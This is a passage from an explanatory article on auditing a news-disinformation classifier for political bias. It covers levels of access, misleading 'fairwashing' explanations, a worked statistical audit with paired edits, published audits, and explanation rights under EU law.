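The classifier seems to be worse at telling reliable and unreliable outlets apart on the right. The first row alone looks like a bias against the right, but a classifier that was simply quicker to flag right-leaning text would also catch more of the questionable right-leaning outlets, and this one caught fewer. The two faults need different remedies, and an auditor who compared only the wrong flags would have confused them.

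Recognising individual outlets probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same kind of model to name the outlet, its F1 score was only 0.14, so the auditor should also look for cues that many outlets with the same leaning share.

These rates use the outlet's rating as the correct label for each article. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from both reliable and unreliable outlets and judged only 30 of them likely or almost certain to lack credibility. To support a claim about wrongly flagged articles, people need to judge the articles themselves, ideally without seeing the outlet or the score. Otherwise a gap between left and right may come from the outlet ratings rather than the classifier.

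### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for a fixed set of articles | Compare error rates between groups, fit a small imitator | Testing whether a passage or an outlet's name changed a score |
| Unlimited queries | Also score edited articles and run LIME or SHAP | Finding out where the classifier learned a cue |
| Weights and training data | Also use gradients, retrain copies and count how often a cue occurs under each label | Seeing how a platform acts on the score, unless the owner documents it |

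Researchers call access by queries "black-box" and access to the network's internals "white-box". Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and internal test results. They argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much closer scrutiny than queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for any audit and points out that white-box access typically doesn't include the training data.

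The weights can help show that "Kiev" raises the score, but the auditor needs the training articles to see that the spelling came mostly from a few propaganda sites. The number of training articles from each outlet also matters. In Verhoeven and colleagues' analysis, the odds of a correct classification almost doubled with every tenfold increase in that number. A small local paper could therefore be misclassified more often just because the developers collected few of its articles.

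For the claim about political leaning, though, unlimited queries may be more useful than the weights. The claim is about how the classifier behaves, and editing an article and seeing how the output changes tests that more directly than reading millions of weights.

### When the owner controls the explanation

The owner of a system can make its explanations look harmless. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews research on "fairwashing", in which an owner explains an unfair model with a substitute that makes similar predictions for reasons that look acceptable. A substitute can mislead in this way even if its fidelity is high. The survey also describes models that discriminate even though their LIME and SHAP explanations look fair. Even publishing all the predictions doesn't rule out misleading explanations if the auditor relies on ones produced after the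 fact.

The main safeguard is to inspect the model directly. An auditor with the weights can run independent explanation software and retest its results with edits. The auditor also needs to check that the weights belong to the live system, for instance by comparing the scores they produce with the live system's scores on articles the owner didn't choose.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that black-box audit results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. This is true only if the auditor queries the version the public uses and that version treats the auditor's articles like everyone else's. For an auditor who can only query the system, complete, natural articles are safer test material than cut-up text, which a system can learn to recognise.

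### A small audit, worked through

Suppose an auditor can query a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 without limit, and suspects that it flags articles from right-leaning outlets more readily than those from left-leaning ones. The auditor collects 400 articles from each side, with 80 on each of five topics. Balancing the topics matters because one side may write more about immigration, for example, and the classifier may flag articles on that subject more often, whoever writes them. Fact-checkers remove any article that contains false claims, so any flag on the remaining articles is an error.

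The number of outlets matters as much as the number of articles, because articles from one outlet tend to get similar treatment. The usual correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of articles per outlet and ρ measures how alike the verdicts within an outlet are. Take the error rates above, 13.8% and 21.0%, and assume that ρ is 0.05. With four outlets per side and 100 articles from each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 7.2 percentage points runs from −5.6 to 19.9, so there may be no gap at all. With 40 outlets per side and ten articles from each, it runs from 0.9 to 13.5. The auditor scores 800 articles either way, but only the second sample gives reasonable evidence of a difference.

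The next step is to find out what causes it, and explanations save a great deal of work here. The auditor runs an attribution method on a separate batch of flagged articles and lists the cues that recur, such as outlets' names, "regime" and "border", as candidates for testing. The list should also include every outlet name and a few topic words chosen in advance, because attribution can miss a cue whose effect is small or varies with context.

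To test an outlet's name, the auditor takes new articles and makes two versions of each. One names a left-leaning outlet as the publisher and the other names a right-leaning outlet with the same reliability rating. Everything else stays identical. If ψ is the share of pairs in which the two verdicts differ, and δ is the difference in flagging rate between the versions, the number of pairs needed is about

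n = [1.96√ψ + 0.842√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

| Difference in flagging rate | 5% of verdicts differ | 10% differ | 20% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 979 pairs | 1,960 pairs | 3,920 pairs |
| 5 points | 155 pairs | 312 pairs | 626 pairs |
| 10 points | – | 77 pairs | 155 pairs |

More pairs are needed when verdicts change in both directions, because the changes partly cancel out. Pairing still takes fewer articles than comparing two separate sets, which would require about 1,094 articles in each set to detect a rise from 20% to 25%, even without the correction for outlets.

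Say the auditor tests 320 pairs. In 24 of them the classifier flags only the version with the right-leaning name, and in eight it flags only the other version. The difference is 16/320, or 5 points, and McNemar's test gives

(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 8

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. If this was the only cue tested, the result is strong evidence that the name affects verdicts. If the auditor tested 20 cues, one of them would be expected to pass the 5% level by chance, and a cautious threshold would be 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The result misses that, so the auditor should repeat the test on fresh articles before accusing anyone. Comparing the log-odds within each pair would also help, because a change from 0.95 to 0.85 leaves the verdict alone but is still evidence that the name matters.

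Even a clear result would apply only to the two names tested. A claim about political leaning in general needs many pairs of outlets.

Testing manipulation against topic takes four groups of articles. The flagging rates might be:

| Topic | Neutral wording | Insults added |
|---|---|---|
| School meals | 5% | 20% |
| Arms deliveries | 30% | 45% |

Adding insults raises the rate by 15 points for both topics, so the classifier responds to manipulation. But changing the topic raises it by 25 points, so the claim that it doesn't respond to topic is false. A faithful explanation could mark "puppet regime" in article after article about arms without revealing the effect of topic. The comparison of topics is weaker than the comparison of wording, because changing a single feature can't turn a report on school meals into one on arms deliveries. The auditor has to match the articles on length, type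 of outlet and style, and accept that some differences will remain.

### Published audits of deployed systems

Published audits of deployed news systems have often used only the systems' outputs. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) rated the outlets in Google's results on a seven-step scale from far left to far right. A ratings site covered 951 of the 3,082 British and American sources, and GPT-4o supplied ratings for another 307. The remaining 59% of sources were unrated, but they accounted for only 28% of the results.

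*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) examined 366,087 citations by AI search systems, of which 9% went to news outlets. It inferred each outlet's political leaning from whether Democratic or Republican users tended to share its links, and these ratings covered 98.6% of the news citations. An outlet's audience can lean differently from its editorial line, so an audit that measures leaning by one should check whether the result holds with the other.

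Both studies can show which outlets the systems favoured in practice, but neither tests a disinformation classifier. The systems' outputs alone couldn't show whether a particular phrase or outlet name caused a ranking. The unrated outlets are another gap, since a classifier is more likely to get small outlets wrong.

The largest set of official audits comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these are services that 10% of the EU's population visit monthly, and the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of search engines in August 2026. The auditors assess whether a company meets its obligations under the Act, which is much broader than whether one classifier's explanations are faithful. Companies can also remove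 confidential information from the published reports.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) caution in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that this year's audits and companies' own risk assessments don't address whether firms are keeping users safe. For example, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but it was unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. An auditor can't calculate recall without knowing how many AI-generated videos TikTok failed to label. Similarly, a count of the articles a news classifier flagged isn't enough to calculate its recall.

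### Whether the law requires reasons for each passage

As of December 2026, none of the main EU rules expressly requires a company to say which passages led to a classifier's decision.

The closest duty owed to a publisher is in Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). A hosting service that removes or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must generally send whoever posted it a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, any use of automated means, and the legal or contractual ground, with an explanation of why the content falls under it. It must also be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. The publisher of the arms article could argue that this requires identifying the offending sentence, which seems a fair reading for a long article. But a moderator could satisfy the duty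 by explaining which rule the sentence breaks, even if the classifier had responded to the outlet's name.

The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to requiring a faithful explanation in case C-203/22, about a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The Court suggests it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is much like the test with edited pairs. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which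 decides how much the customer may see.

On this reasoning, highlights from an independently trained model like CATS would be a poor answer, because they don't describe the procedure the company applied. But the judgment interprets data protection law, which protects people and their personal data. A publishing company with a demoted article generally couldn't rely on it, though a freelance journalist whose account a platform closes automatically might be able to.

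The AI Act's right to explanation is narrower still. The European Commission's *Article 86* (text as of July 2026) limits it to decisions based on certain high-risk systems that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can ask for the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", which need not include passages. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises the high-risk areas, which include employment, credit scoring, law enforcement and elections, but not news classification as such. An ordinary disinformation classifier probably wouldn't qualify, though a tool meant to influence how people vote might.

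The right in Article 86 may also have little practical use before 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left the article in place but postponed until then the rules that define and regulate these high-risk systems.

The final text of the same amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, including systems built into very large platforms (Council of the EU, 2026). The Office can appoint independent experts to help. These powers could matter more to auditors, but the Office can use them only to supervise duties under the AI Act, and few of those are likely to apply to a news classifier that isn't high-risk. A publisher has no equivalent right to demand access.
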